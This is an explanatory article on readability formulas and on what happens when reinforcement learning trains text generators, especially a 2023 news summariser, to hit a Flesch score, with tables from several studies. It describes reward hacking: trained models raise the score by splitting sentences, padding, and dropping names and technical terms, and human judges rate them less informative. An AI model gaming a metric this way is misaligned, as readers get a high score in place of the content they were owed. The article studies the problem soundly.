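# Trade-offs when reinforcement learning optimises a single readability score in text generation

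## What a readability score counts and how reinforcement learning uses it

A readability formula uses a few counts, usually sentence length and word length, to estimate how hard a text is to read. Editors, armed forces and insurance regulators have used such formulas for decades. More recently, researchers have used them in reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic summarisers. The model writes a text, a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it writes high-scoring texts more often.

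The common readability formulas have no term for meaning. A summary can gain points by dropping a name or replacing an exact word with a vague one. Some of this loss comes with any simplification, and a careful editor rewriting a medical article for twelve-year-olds should leave things out. Training a model to raise a score can remove more than simplification requires. To measure the extra loss, the trained model is usually compared with the supervised baseline, which is the same model after it has learned from example texts but before reinforcement learning starts. If the two versions write equally easy texts and the later one conveys less, the difference is due to optimising the score.

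### The three formulas

Rudolf Flesch, an Austrian lawyer who fled the Nazis in 1938, took up readability as a doctoral student at Columbia University. Oxford University Press' *Reading, writing and readability* (2019), a short account of his career, describes the formula in his 1943 dissertation. Names and personal pronouns counted in a text's favour, and prefixes and suffixes counted against it. The simpler version that made him famous followed in an article, Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*. It needs only average sentence length and average word length, and it is the Flesch Reading Ease score (FRE):

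FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text, and most prose scores between 0 and 100. Names improved a text's rating in the 1943 version, but the later version counts syllables, so a long name lowers the score.

A later guide for lawyers and consumers, Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, sets 60 as the minimum for plain English. It also matches scores to school grades and lists publications that Flesch had tested:

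| FRE | US school level | An example and its score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 5th grade | Comics, 92 |
| 80 to 90 | 6th grade | Consumer ads in magazines, 82 |
| 70 to 80 | 7th grade | *Movie Screen*, 75 |
| 60 to 70 | 8th and 9th grade | *Reader's Digest*, 65 |
| 50 to 60 | 10th to 12th grade | *Time*, 52 |
| 30 to 50 | College | *New York Times*, 39 |
| 0 to 30 | College graduate | Standard auto insurance policy, 10 |

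The second formula came from the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. The researchers blanked out every fifth word and asked the readers to fill the gaps. They assigned a passage to a school grade when half the readers at that grade filled at least 35 percent of the gaps correctly. A regression of those grades on the two Flesch counts produced what people now call the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

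Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Here lower means easier. The Automated Readability Index (ARI), which dates from 1967 and had early use in the Air Force, also gives a grade, but it counts characters where the other two count syllables:

ARI = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

Machines count characters more reliably than syllables, and the first users of the ARI collected the counts on a modified typewriter as they typed. The Navy team refitted this formula too and got different constants. *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer, 2023), a study of news summaries, gives the original constants. All three formulas are rough predictors at best. Kincaid and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.70 between existing formulas and schoolchildren's comprehension scores, which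 leaves about half the variation unexplained.

### What moves the score

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word has an FRE of 206.835 − 20.3 − 135.36 = 51.2, about the level of *Time*. The table shows how the score changes as a writer first cuts every sentence in half and then shortens the words.

| Words per sentence | Syllables per word | FRE | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|
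| 20 | 1.6 | 51.2 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 61.3 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 78.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 90.1 | 3.2 |

The two formulas respond differently to the same edits. Between the first row and the third, halving sentence length accounts for a little over a third of the gain in FRE but more than 60 percent of the fall in grade level. It also lowers the ARI by five grades. A model trained on a grade formula can therefore improve its score considerably just by adding full stops.

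Kincaid and colleagues called it "fairly simple" to cut sentences in two when a formula includes sentence length, and thought word length much harder to change mechanically. Flesch recommended shortening sentences this way, telling writers to "sprinkle periods over your piece of writing". But a text that averages 1.6 syllables per word has a Flesch Reading Ease score of only 70.5 even if every sentence is one word long, so it can't reach 90 unless its words change.

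At 10 words per sentence, an FRE of 90 requires an average of about 1.26 syllables per word, or roughly 38 syllables in a 30-word summary. Every word has at least one syllable, so the longer words can add only eight more in total, and the name "University of California" uses seven of those.

Each word affects the score more in a short text. Replacing a four-syllable word with a one-syllable word adds about 8.5 points in a 30-word summary but only 1.3 in a 200-word text. Changing "investigate" to "probe" raises the score exactly as much as changing "cholesterol" to "fat", although only the second changes what the sentence claims. Names and technical terms lower the score most because they tend to be long and rarely have short synonyms, so the way to avoid their syllables is to generalise or omit them. The formula also counts a repeated word in full each time, so Kincaid and colleagues expected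 recurring technical words to push a manual's computed difficulty above what a trained technician experiences.

Deleting words or adding padding can raise the score, just as substituting words can. Suppose the 30-word summary has two sentences and 48 syllables, for an FRE of about 56. Deleting one four-syllable word raises it to about 64. Adding a ten-word sentence of one-syllable words to the original summary raises it to about 71, even if the sentence contributes nothing. None of the three formulas includes the length of the whole text, so optimising the score can make a summary shorter or longer than it should be.

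Flesch's own examples of his scale show that a sentence can score higher by leaving out information. "John loves Mary" scores 92, and "John has a profound affection for Mary" scores 67. A third version, which scores 32, adds that John seldom displays emotion, that the affection is only alleged, and that he has cooler feelings for Lucy, Fran and Sue. Flesch was right that this long sentence is hard to read, but the two easier versions omit these details.

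### One round of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on text is simpler in outline than the same method in games or robotics. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the model usually takes a single step per episode: one prompt, one complete answer, one reward. For a summariser that trains on FRE, a round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt, for example a news article with the instruction to summarise it for a seventh-grader.
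2. The model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities. A second attempt at the same prompt will usually differ.
3. A program computes the FRE of the finished summary and turns it into a reward, the number that training tries to increase.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. Tokens from summaries that did better than expected become more probable, and tokens from summaries that did worse become less probable.

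The model receives one reward for the whole text, with no indication of which words produced it. If a summary scores higher because it happens to omit the name of a drug, the update makes that omission more probable, along with everything else in the summary. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns to make such omissions regularly.

The two algorithms common in this work define "better than expected" differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, typically another copy of the language model, to predict the reward. The "advantage" is the actual reward minus the predicted reward, and it determines the strength of the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, has no second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward,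 and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four summaries of one article score 50, 60, 70 and 80, the average is 65, the standard deviation is 11.2, and the advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Both algorithms also clip the update, which limits how much one batch of texts can change the model.

GRPO's division makes a trivial difference in readability score push the model as strongly as a large one. Four summaries that score 64, 65, 66 and 67 get exactly the same advantages as the four above. Lambert notes this bias towards groups with little variation, and some variants of GRPO leave the division out for that reason. Where it stays in, the pressure towards shorter words does not weaken just because the summaries have become alike.

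### The KL penalty

Left alone, an algorithm of either kind will move the model wherever the reward leads. The standard brake is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's word probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, which is usually the supervised baseline. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

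where β sets the strength of the brake. The KL term is the average, over texts that the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text is under the trained model than under the reference. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one leaves it free to pursue the reward. In PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token. GRPO puts it directly into the training objective, outside the comparison within the group.

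The penalty discourages unusual text, which helps prevent gibberish, but it is less effective at preventing lost content. A fluent summary that omits the drug's name may be nearly as probable under the reference model as one that includes it, in which case the penalty for the omission is small.

### Highest score or requested level

One way to turn a readability formula into a reward is to give larger rewards for easier text. The formula has no built-in limit at a sensible level of difficulty. Flesch Reading Ease (FRE), for example, continues past 100 to a maximum of 121.2, which a text reaches when every sentence is a single one-syllable word.

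The other way is to reward closeness to the score or grade level requested in the prompt. The reward is largest when the text's score equals the request and falls as the score moves away in either direction; Ribeiro and colleagues use a bell curve. A model trained on this reward has no incentive to write at 95 when the request is 70. It can also learn to write harder text on request, which a reward for the highest score would never teach.

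The pressure a requested readability level puts on the model depends on the model's starting score. If the supervised baseline already scores about 51, it barely has to change to meet a request for 50, but it must gain about 39 points to meet a request for 90. Halving 20-word sentences adds about 10 points. The rest must come from using words with fewer syllables, which in a 30-word summary means cutting the total from 48 syllables to about 38. So when the user requests very easy text, even a reward that gives no extra credit for exceeding the target can push the model strongly to drop or replace names and technical terms. Hitting the target exactly is also little evidence of quality, because a good summary and an uninformative one can both score 70.

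### Goodhart's law

The general principle is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Readability formulas became targets early. Flesch told writers to shorten words and sentences until they got the score they wanted, and the Air Force required the narrative parts of the technical orders for its C-5A aircraft to score at tenth grade or lower on the ARI.

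The Navy's regression shows why the law applies. It was fitted to passages from ordinary manuals, in which shorter words and sentences were associated with better comprehension. Part of that link is probably causal, because long sentences tax memory. Part of it may exist because writers who understand the subject and think about the reader tend both to explain things well and to use short words. Shortening the words in a finished text does not improve the explanation. The relation also held only within the range of the sampled passages, and a model under strong pressure to raise its score will produce texts quite unlike any Navy manual.

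Researchers call this outcome reward hacking: raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes it to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score, and training drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce. The survey applies this explanation mostly to learned evaluators and answer-checkers. FRE is an extreme case because it reduces a whole text to its total words, sentences and syllables.

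Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this pattern for learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the "gold" standard, in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its judgements. When they optimised a language model against the proxies, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. The gold reward followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α controls the early gain and β (not the penalty weight above) controls how soon the decline begins. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

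In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, halting the model sooner on the same curve without leading to a better one, though they warned that this result could depend on their settings. Larger proxies with more training data reached a higher peak, but more data cannot improve FRE because its constants are fixed. Their experiment does not establish that a readability reward must follow the same curve, and for FRE the "gold" standard is whatever readers would judge to be a good simple text.

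### How researchers measure what is lost

To see whether quality falls while the score rises, researchers need a second measurement that does not depend on word and sentence length. Four automatic ones recur:

- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, gaps allowed, in the output and in a human-written reference. Its F1 version balances the share of the reference covered against the share of the output.
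- BERTScore matches each word of one text with the word nearest in meaning in the other, using a language model's numerical representations, so a synonym earns partial credit.
- FactCC is a classifier that judges whether a source document supports a summary's claims.
- SARI, a measure for text simplification, compares the output with both the original and human simplifications, and scores the words that the output keeps, adds and deletes.

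Ribeiro and colleagues use ROUGE-L and BERTScore to measure the quality of a summary and FactCC to measure its faithfulness to the article. ROUGE-L and BERTScore usually compare a summary with a single reference, written at whatever reading level its author used. An accurate summary in simpler words will therefore score lower, so simplification itself causes part of any drop in these scores. FactCC can score a summary too high, because one that contains almost no information can still be consistent with its source.

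For that reason, the better studies also measure informativeness, which is how much of the source's important content a text conveys, either by asking people to judge it or by testing readers on the content. Some also check length faithfulness, which is how closely the outputs match the length of human-written texts for the same task and level.

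## Tests of whether readability formulas track ease of reading

Training a model on a readability formula makes sense only if text with a better score is easier to read. Three studies tested that assumption without training a model on any formula.

### Meaningless edits

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, deliberately damaged sentences written by five automatic simplification systems. The systems had simplified text from Newsela, a collection of news articles that editors have rewritten at several levels of difficulty. The researchers made six trivial edits, applied each to between 10 and 100 percent of the sentences, and averaged the results over 100 random runs.

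They tracked SARI and BLEU alongside the Flesch-Kincaid grade. BLEU counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human simplification. The table gives the results after they edited every sentence from Dress-Ls, the system with the best SARI and BLEU.

| Edit to every sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
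| Insert "the" at a random place | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.70 | 0.199 | 0.361 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with a full stop | 1.44 | 0.198 | 0.360 |
| Insert a full stop at a random place | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

Inserting a full stop in a random place lowered the grade by more than three and a half years of schooling, although it usually leaves two fragments. Inserting "the" raised the grade, because the longer sentence adds about 0.39 and the extra short word takes off only about 0.22. A system called Hybrid reached a grade of −0.07 with the last edit in the table.

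Much lighter tampering was enough to change a ranking. Adding a stray full stop to one sentence in ten lowered Dress-Ls's readability grade from 5.02 to 4.54, which put it ahead of Hybrid, the previous best. Its BLEU fell only to 0.233 and its SARI stayed the same, so it still led on both. With full stops added to 30 percent of sentences, its grade was 3.6. The human simplifications in the same test set work out at about grade 4.

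SARI hardly changed under any edit, partly because "the" is so common that adding it often matches a word in the human version, which roughly offsets the loss on longer word sequences. A researcher who trains a model on a formula and relies on SARI to catch damage could therefore miss much of it. BLEU fell by up to 28 percent, but inserting a stray full stop lowered it more than replacing the longest word with "the", even though the longest word is often the name or technical term that the sentence is about.

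The readability grade can mislead even without tampering. Hybrid's unedited output had the best grade of the five systems but a BLEU of only 0.108, less than half that of Dress-Ls. Hybrid never split a sentence and went from an average of 23 words per sentence to 12 by deleting words, which probably explains the low BLEU.

No readers took part in this study. A trained model is also unlikely to insert full stops at random, because a KL penalty discourages such unusual text. It is more likely to raise its score by splitting sentences at grammatical points.

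### How many pieces readers want

Splitting a 24-word sentence into two equal parts without changing its words raises FRE by 12.2 points. Going from two equal parts to three adds another 4.1 points, and going from three to four adds 2.0. Each further cut adds less, but none lowers the score.

Readers' preferences did not follow that pattern. Nomoto (2023), in *The Fewer Splits are Better*, showed people a complex sentence, a version in two sentences and a version in three. He used 221 such sets and collected seven judgements on each from online workers, all native English speakers with at least a college degree. Humans wrote all the three-sentence versions and 108 of the two-sentence versions, and a language model wrote the other 113.

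Between 65 and 67 percent of answers favoured splitting the original into two sentences over leaving it whole, and 61 or 62 percent favoured splitting it into three. When the workers compared the two splits directly, 58 percent of answers called the two-sentence version easier to understand and 40 percent the three-sentence one. The figures were the same whether a person or the model had made the two-sentence version. Ratings for grammar and preserved meaning barely differed, but fluency scored 4.04 on a five-point scale for two sentences and about 3.7 for three.

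Nomoto calls the reason "something of a mystery" and suggests that extra splits may disrupt the links between sentences. For example, one of his items is about the clubs that a player named Akeem Priestley belongs to, and its three-sentence version opens every sentence with the player's full name. The table gives that version's scores, with syllables counted by hand, and adds a variant that uses "he" in the second and third sentences.

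| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | FRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 24 | 1.42 | 62.6 |
| Two sentences | 11 | 1.45 | 72.6 |
| Three sentences, name repeated | 8 | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Three sentences with "he" | 7.3 | 1.45 | 76.3 |

The formula's result matches the judgement of most readers on this item because repeating the name adds syllables. The match disappears if a writer replaces the name with a pronoun. Training on the score would push a model towards the version in the last row, but the experiment did not test whether readers would prefer that version to two sentences.

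This may be why the classic formulas did better in the study than its main result suggests. Nomoto kept FRE and the Flesch-Kincaid grade among the six factors in his model of the choice between two and three sentences, and concluded that they had a large influence on readers. His figures support only a small one. Removing FRE from the final model worsened its estimated predictive fit by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3, compared with 64 points for removing fluency and 8 for removing the number of splits.

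All of these are opinions about which text is easier, from well-educated adults, and none of the texts had more than three pieces.

### Scores and eye movements

Researchers can measure how people read instead of asking them how easy a text is. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used eye-movement recordings to do this in *Surprisal Takes It All*. The first version of the study covered 360 native speakers of English. The latest covers 638 adults, both native and non-native speakers, and 20 scoring methods, six of them traditional formulas.

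The readers saw 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, each either in its original form or in a version that an editor had simplified for English learners. The simplified paragraphs averaged 97 words, against 120 for the originals, and their sentences averaged 17 words, against 21. A computer assigned the versions at random and a camera tracked where each reader looked. When text is easier, readers should look at each word for less time, skip more words and jump back less often.

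For every sentence and its simplified version, the researchers calculated the changes in the readability score and in the reading measures, then correlated the two. Comparing two versions of the same sentence keeps the topic constant, so the correlation isn't inflated by differences in difficulty between topics, such as monetary policy and football.

The November 2025 version of *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* covered 611 readers and 18 methods. The table gives some of its correlations with reading speed in words per second. Word length is the average number of characters per word, and word frequency is how common the words are. Surprisal is how unexpected each word is, given the words before it, according to a small language model. The last column, calculated from the formulas, shows how much each score changes when a writer splits 20-word sentences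 in half and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Sentences | Passages | Gain from halving sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | 0.38 | 0.36 | |
| Surprisal | 0.37 | 0.40 | |
| Coleman-Liau (formula) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.5 grades |
| Word frequency | 0.34 | 0.29 | |
| Dale-Chall (formula) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.5 grades |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (language model) | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Flesch Reading Ease (formula) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 10 points |
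| GPT-5 (language model) | 0.22 | 0.20 | |
| Automated Readability Index (formula) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 5.0 grades |
| Flesch-Kincaid (formula) | 0.14 | 0.21 | 3.9 grades |
| Gunning Fog (formula) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 4.0 grades |
| Lexile (commercial system) | 0.04 | 0.07 | |

Average word length did better than every formula on single sentences, but it accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in how much simplification sped up reading. Flesch Reading Ease accounted for about 6 percent and the Flesch-Kincaid grade for 2 percent. Newer methods did no better. The researchers asked six large language models from 2024 and 2025 to rate the texts, using four different prompts, and found weak correlations throughout. Almost no formula or system predicted how often readers jumped back in the text.

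Coleman-Liau and Dale-Chall tracked reading speed best. Both depend mostly on the words and barely change when a sentence is split. Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog and the ARI change a lot when a sentence is split, and they did worst. Six formulas are too few to prove it, but these results suggest that sentence length is a weaker guide to reading speed than the words are. Sentence length is also easier to change, and some models learn to exploit this in training.

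The correlations would probably be modest for any measure, because simplification had a modest effect. *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension* (Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues), a companion analysis of the native speakers, found that the editor's versions made reading easier for 42 percent of them. The study covers adults reading English news. It leaves out children, for whom publishers often use these formulas, and machine-simplified text.

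### Description and target

There are still good reasons to use the formulas. They take almost no compute, which matters when training has to score millions of drafts, and anyone can check a score by hand and see which count produced it. FRE also tracked reading speed about as well as GPT-5 did.

Readability formulas were fitted to comprehension, and a reader can go quickly through a passage and misunderstand it. Flesch based his 1943 formula on 376 school test passages with eight questions each, and it predicted the grade of children who could answer three-quarters of the questions. He reused those tests for the 1948 version. Judging such a formula by eye movements is therefore a little unfair, although Flesch wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read would have been a better basis, if anyone had collected them. But Tanprasert and Kauchak write that nobody has shown that the Flesch-Kincaid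 grade affects actual comprehension.

What the defence establishes is that the formulas describe ordinary human writing reasonably well. Using one as a target requires something stronger, that changing the score changes the ease of reading. A simple model shows the gap. Suppose that

ease = a × score + b × clarity + chance

where clarity stands for everything the formula omits, such as good order, precise words and a familiar topic. Because careful writers tend to do well on both, a researcher who compares many human texts finds a slope of a + b × k, where k is how much clarity typically rises with each point of score. Now let a model raise the score of one text by d points. Ease changes by a × d + b × (the change in clarity). The model gets the k part only if clarity happens to improve as well, and if clarity falls far enough, the text becomes harder while its score goes up.

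In one study, inserting full stops at random greatly improved the readability score but made the text much less clear. In another, a third sentence reduced fluency. In the eye-tracking study, the correlation between the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the time readers spent on each word was 0.12 higher across different texts than between two versions of the same text. For surprisal, the difference was only 0.04. The formula therefore partly measures topic, since difficult subjects tend to come with long words and long sentences. A model rewriting an article is supposed to keep the topic, so that part of the correlation doesn't help it unless it leaves out the difficult material.

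Tanprasert and Kauchak point out that the formulas' developers used only passages written by people, mostly without errors. A formula can ignore grammar and sense in such passages because the writers have already taken care of both. When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on the score, neither is assured in the text it generates.

Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend that researchers replace the readability score with average sentence length, syllables per word and the share of sentences split, and use these to explain what a system does rather than to rank systems. In their data, these numbers show that Hybrid shortened its sentences by deletion. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend surprisal as a measure of readability, but they tested it only as a way to describe texts. A model trained to lower surprisal could do so by writing predictable sentences that tell the reader little.

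## News summaries trained to hit a requested Flesch score

The most detailed measurements of the trade-off come from a 2023 experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a news summariser to hit a requested FRE score. They compared it with its supervised baseline at four requested levels, using automatic measures of content and accuracy as well as paid human judges.

The models are old, and this training is no longer needed just to get an easy summary. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5, a leading commercial model of the time, for summaries suited to a sixth-grade student, the results averaged 44.2 on FRE, compared with 37.0 for a college student, so changing the audience made little difference. Prompting works much better now. Bhojwani, Kain and Xu (2026), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to summarise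 about 2,000 articles from the same news collection in short sentences and common words. A program scored each summary and prompted GPT-4o for a simpler one if the score was below 90. About 650 summaries passed at the first attempt, and most passed within four attempts.

Prompting still gives only loose control of Flesch scores. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested how GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other recent models answered research questions for audiences at different levels. Answer length almost always changed in the right direction, but Flesch scores changed inconsistently.

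The 2023 experiment is still worth studying because it measured the same model on the same articles, at each requested reading level, before and after training on the Flesch score.

### The model before reinforcement learning

The researchers started from Flan-T5-Large, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters that Google released in 2022. They fine-tuned it on CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles paired with short bullet-point highlights, which served as the reference summaries.

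During fine-tuning, the instruction for each article included the FRE score of its reference summary, for example "with a readability level of 62". The model learned from these examples what a summary at a given score looks like, and a user could then request any score. The researchers call this supervised baseline ScoreInstruct. They stopped training it when its ROUGE score on held-out articles levelled off. They also trained CategoryInstruct, a variant whose instructions named an audience such as an 11-year-old student, and an uncontrolled summariser whose instructions specified no level.

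The test used only articles with an FRE below 50, so that most requests would call for text at least as easy as the article. The baseline only partly followed the requests. Summaries requested at 90 and 30 averaged 67.6 and 41.1, a gap of 26.5 points instead of 60. Supervised training rewards the model for predicting each next word of a human summary, not for the score of the finished text. Very easy human summaries are probably also rare in the dataset, since the uncontrolled summariser averaged 50.1.

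### The Gaussian reward

Reinforcement learning adds the missing check. The bell-shaped reward is a normal (Gaussian) curve scaled so that its peak is 1. For a summary that scores d points away from the request:

reward = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = 10, which gives exp(−d² / 200)

The researchers divided the FRE scale into school levels about 20 points wide and set σ to half that width. A summary 10 points from the requested score therefore still gets a reward of 0.61.

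| Gap from the request (FRE points) | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 13.3 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 22.5 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.0003 |

The reward curve is steepest 10 points from the target and almost flat far away. Moving from a gap of 15 to a gap of 10 adds 0.28 to the reward, while moving from 40 to 35 adds 0.002. The uncontrolled summariser is about 40 points short of a request for 90, so nearly all its drafts would get almost no reward and the algorithm would have little to learn from. The supervised baseline has an average gap of 22.5 for the same request, which gives a reward of about 0.08, and some of its drafts come closer. This is a practical reason to start from the baseline, but the researchers did so to keep its ability to pick out the important points and write coherently.

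PPO then adjusted the model. In the training code, published as Amazon's *controllable readability summarization*, the reward has no term for length, and the only limit is a cap of 256 tokens. The code also computes how similar the summary's meaning is to the article's, but gives that similarity zero weight in the reward.

The remaining protection is the KL penalty, which starts at a weight of 0.05. Reducing the gap from 22.5 points to 13.3 adds 0.33 to the reward, and at the starting weight a KL divergence of about 6.7 would cancel that gain. At that divergence, a summary written by the trained model is typically around 800 times more probable under that model than under the baseline. The software can change the weight during training, so this is only a rough guide, but a model could move a long way from the baseline before the penalty exceeded the gain in reward.

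The script assigns each training article a requested score from a list of 27, ranging from 10 to 95. The listed scores average about 61, and nine are 83 or higher. The baseline's summaries averaged well below 61, so most of the available reward would come from making the text easier to read.

### Results by requested level

The table compares the two models on the test articles. The gap is the average absolute difference between a summary's Flesch score and the requested score.

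| Requested FRE | Baseline FRE | RL FRE | Baseline gap | RL gap | Baseline ROUGE-L | RL ROUGE-L | Change in ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 67.6 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 28.6 | −6.8 |
| 70 | 57.7 | 64.7 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 38.3 | 33.2 | −5.1 |
| 50 | 48.4 | 53.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 38.6 | 35.0 | −3.7 |
| 30 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | −2.3 |

When the requested Flesch score was 90, reinforcement learning raised the summaries' average score by 10 points but left it 12 points short. The gap fell from 22.5 to 13.3, which corresponds to a rise from 0.08 to 0.41 on the reward curve. When the requested score was 70, the gap fell from 13.6 to 9.0, and the corresponding reward rose from about 0.40 to 0.67.

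Control hardly improved at the other two levels. When the request was 50, the baseline already averaged 48.4, and training raised the average to 53.5. At 30, the model needed to write harder text but wrote slightly easier text, so it missed the target by a little more than the baseline did. ROUGE-L still fell by 3.7 points at 50 and 2.3 points at 30, so the summaries matched the human-written references less closely.

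Reinforcement learning made the summaries easier to read at every requested level, including the one where the request was for harder text. The researchers do not explain this, but it probably happened because the model uses the same parameters for every request. A general tendency to choose shorter words raises the reward a lot when the request is 90 or 70 and lowers it only a little when the request is 30. If a third of the training requests were above 80, as in the released script, that tendency would raise the average reward.

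Some of the gain in readability also showed up in other formulas. At a requested Flesch score of 90, the Coleman-Liau index, which uses characters per word and the number of sentences, fell from 8.7 to 6.9. The Dale-Chall score, which counts words outside a list that fourth-graders know, fell from 9.0 to 8.0. These two tracked reading speed best among the traditional formulas in the eye-movement study, so the model probably chose easier words.

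Some of the loss in ROUGE-L comes with easier text even for the baseline, which scored 38.6 at a requested Flesch score of 50 and 35.4 at 90. BERTScore fell less steeply with training but followed a similar pattern, from 0.878 to 0.856 at a requested score of 90 and from 0.881 to 0.873 at 30.

### How people rated the summaries

Ribeiro and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge readability and informativeness. They asked workers to choose the easiest and hardest of three texts because this takes no training, unlike judging a text's exact school level.

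The researchers turned workers' choices into ratings with a system designed for multi-player games, related to the Elo ratings in chess. Each combination of a method and a requested level counted as a player, so four methods at four levels made 16 players. The human-written highlights and the uncontrolled summariser brought the total to 18. A thousand times, the researchers drew three of the 18 summaries of one article at random. The summary that a worker marked as most readable won that game, and the least readable one lost. Ratings started at 25 and changed with each result. In another round of the same kind, workers chose the most and least informative summaries.

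The researchers screened the workers with qualification tests, mixed in questions with known answers, and removed people who answered too fast or too badly. Two workers judged each set of three. Readability was judged by 22 people and informativeness by 28, and no one could judge more than a third of the sets.

Each player's rating also has a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty in that rating. Most are between 2.1 and 2.5. The difference between two ratings is less certain than either rating, so the table gives the change from baseline to RL with its own standard deviation, calculated by treating the two errors as independent.

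| Requested FRE | Readability, baseline | Readability, RL | Change | Informativeness, baseline | Informativeness, RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 33.4 | 34.7 | +1.3 ± 3.3 | 21.2 | 7.9 | −13.3 ± 4.1 |
| 70 | 23.3 | 31.1 | +7.8 ± 3.2 | 29.0 | 21.8 | −7.3 ± 3.2 |
| 50 | 22.8 | 29.5 | +6.6 ± 3.3 | 31.9 | 23.7 | −8.2 ± 3.1 |
| 30 | 25.4 | 30.0 | +4.6 ± 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.1 | +1.6 ± 3.2 |

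Informativeness fell most at a requested score of 90, where the RL summaries got the lowest rating of all 18 players by a wide margin. The loss was slightly larger at 50 than at 70. At 30 the rating rose, but by much less than the uncertainty. There is good evidence that training made the summaries less informative at 50, 70 and 90, but none that it did so at 30.

Readers' ratings of readability did not follow the FRE scores. At requested scores of 70 and 50, FRE rose by only 7 and 5 points and the summaries lost some content, but readers found them clearly easier. At 90, FRE rose by 10 points and the summaries lost much more content, but the readers' rating barely moved.

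One possible reason is that the baseline's summaries at 90 already had the second-highest readability rating in the pool, which leaves less room for improvement. A small gain would also be hard to detect with this design. With 18 players and 1,000 sets, any two players appear together in only about 20 sets, so the comparison between the two models at a given level depends mostly on how each did against the other players.

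The ratings are also relative. They rank the summaries and show roughly how far apart they are, but they do not measure how much a reader understood or remembered. Workers spent a median of 58 seconds on a readability set and 78 seconds on an informativeness set. The standard deviations cover only the uncertainty in the games. A second training run with a different random seed could have produced a somewhat different model, and the researchers do not report one.

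The human-written highlights had the lowest readability rating, 16.1, compared with 18.5 for the uncontrolled summariser. They also rated lower than that summariser for informativeness, at 28.0 compared with 30.2. The highlights are therefore a weak standard for a good simple summary, which is another reason to treat ROUGE-L with caution here.

### Accuracy and length

FactCC gave the RL summaries lower scores for faithfulness to the article at every level.

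| Requested FRE | FactCC, baseline | FactCC, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The largest drop was at a target score of 90, but the differences were small. Scores from a second automatic evaluator, UniEval, showed almost no change in consistency with the article. The RL summaries also scored slightly higher than the baseline's on coherence at every level except 90, where the two tied. This suggests the loss of information was not caused by garbled writing.

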